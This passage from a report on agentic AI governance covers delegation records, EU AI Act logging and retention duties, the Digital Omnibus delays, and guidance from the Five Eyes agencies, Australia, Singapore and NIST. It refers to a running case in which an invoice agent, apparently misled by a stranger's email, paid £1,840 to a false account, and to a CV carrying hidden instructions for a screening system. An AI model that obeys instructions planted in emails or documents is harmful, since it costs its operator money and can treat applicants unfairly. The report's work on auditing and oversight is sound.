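Delegation from one agent to another is harder to record. *AI Identity* reports that chains of delegation have no standard format, and that a project team at the US standards agency NIST considers this a gap that blocks adoption by businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise developers to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also advise barring agents from unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

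Payment companies are building related systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction by signing a mandate, and a hash ties the mandate to the transaction's contents. If the clerk had signed a mandate with the supplier's real account number, a payment to a different account would not have matched it. But the ledger already contained the false number when the agent made the payment, so the clerk might have signed a mandate for the wrong account. *Provable Authority* proposes also checking the agent's authority against the organisation's current records and spending limits just before each transaction.

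A complete chain of delegation for the £1,840 payment would show that the clerk didn't make it personally, which matters a good deal to the clerk. But like the chain of responsibility in an audit, it could leave out the stranger, because nobody delegated anything to them.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

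The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use. The article has no general list of events to record.

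The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, much like an operator. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, which would fall just short of the minimum for a high-risk system, since six months is at least 181 days.

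Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, so they may not cover records held by the model provider or a tool's supplier. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the Act regulates the model and the agent built on it separately. The model provider must supply technical documentation, and the provider of a high-risk agent must take the model's known limitations into account. Article 19 applies to the provider of the high-risk system, so it probably doesn't require a company that supplies only the model to keep a particular customer's text.

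Deployers have other duties that would matter after an injection. They must assign competent people to oversee the system. If they have reason to think that using the system according to its instructions for use may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also ensure that input data is relevant to the system's purpose, but only as far as they control that data, and a company has little control over what strangers send to its mailbox.

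None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026.

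### Agents outside the high-risk rules

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not how it works. Nannini and colleagues list common kinds of agent with the rules that apply to each. One agent on their list extracts data from invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment. It is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Article 12 therefore does not cover the invoice agent in the £1,840 case, even though that agent has access to the company's bank account. Most coding agents and email assistants are not covered either.

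An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, so the logging rules would cover the recruiter's scoring system in David C's example of a CV with hidden instructions. The high-risk category covers threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it can include an agent that unfairly rejects an applicant but exclude one that loses its operator's money.

Legal duties still apply to agents outside the category. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents intended to interact with people or generate content. Data protection law covers most agents that read email, because email usually contains personal data. Neither set of rules gives an auditor a log designed for tracing how the system operated, which Article 12 is meant to provide.

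General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any task counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, for example by setting a general office agent to rank job applicants. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

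Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, companies can't legally sell such agents in the EU without better records.

### Official advice

Most other official texts on agents are advisory. On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries. In a disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general and not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. A company can ignore the guidance without breaking any law, although a customer or insurer might later ask why it did.

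The agencies say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent with access to a bank account and suppliers' details hardly fits that description. A company that followed this advice would probably let the agent sort invoices but leave payment to a clerk or a fixed integration. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is needed before giving it to an agent.

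The rest of their guidance is less restrictive. They recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and new credentials for each privileged task. They may expect many organisations to give agents riskier work than they advise, since these controls would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. They also want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but they don't say how to divide a loss between an operator and its suppliers.

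The Australian Government has added a section on agents to the AI technical standard for its own agencies. Agencies "must" assign a human to be accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them over several steps without supervision. The section also suggests that agencies define who is accountable for data from outside systems, including text from websites. The standard doesn't apply to private companies.

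Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, and the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls it a "living document". According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, it recommends that organisations allocate responsibility internally and use contracts to allocate it among outside parties. Such contracts could settle some disputes between operators and providers, but a small company may have little bargaining power with a large model provider.

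In the United States, NIST launched a programme in February 2026 to help agents work securely on their users' behalf and with one another, according to its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that a NIST centre also published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise agents. This work could eventually produce the missing standard for chains of delegation, but neither the programme nor the concept paper imposes duties on operators.

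### A record of the email, or only of the payment

Some official texts are clearer than others about the need to record what an agent read, such as the email in the £1,840 case.

| Text | Standing | What it asks organisations to record |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Relevant events, with input data named only for certain biometric systems |
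| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Tools used, their results and the information retrieved |
| Australian addendum | Standard for government agencies | Agents' prompts, inputs and outputs, as a "should" |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guide | The agent's planning and reasoning |

Article 12 does require systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, to log the input data that led to a match. A company could argue that because the article lists input data only for these systems, lawmakers did not mean to require it for others. But a log without the text an agent read would often be useless for identifying the risk of injection, which is one of the article's purposes for logging. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* supports reading the article more broadly, since it treats logs as a way to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

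Even a full record of inputs and tool calls may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Its proposed log would also cover the interactions between people and AI systems. For the £1,840, the log might record both what the clerk saw in the approval prompt and that the clerk clicked yes.

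Technical standards, including one on logging, should make Article 12's requirements more precise. Companies that follow the final versions can be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described most of the standards as working drafts, with completion planned for the end of the year. But the standards are for high-risk systems, so the invoice agent's operator will still have to decide whether to keep the emails.
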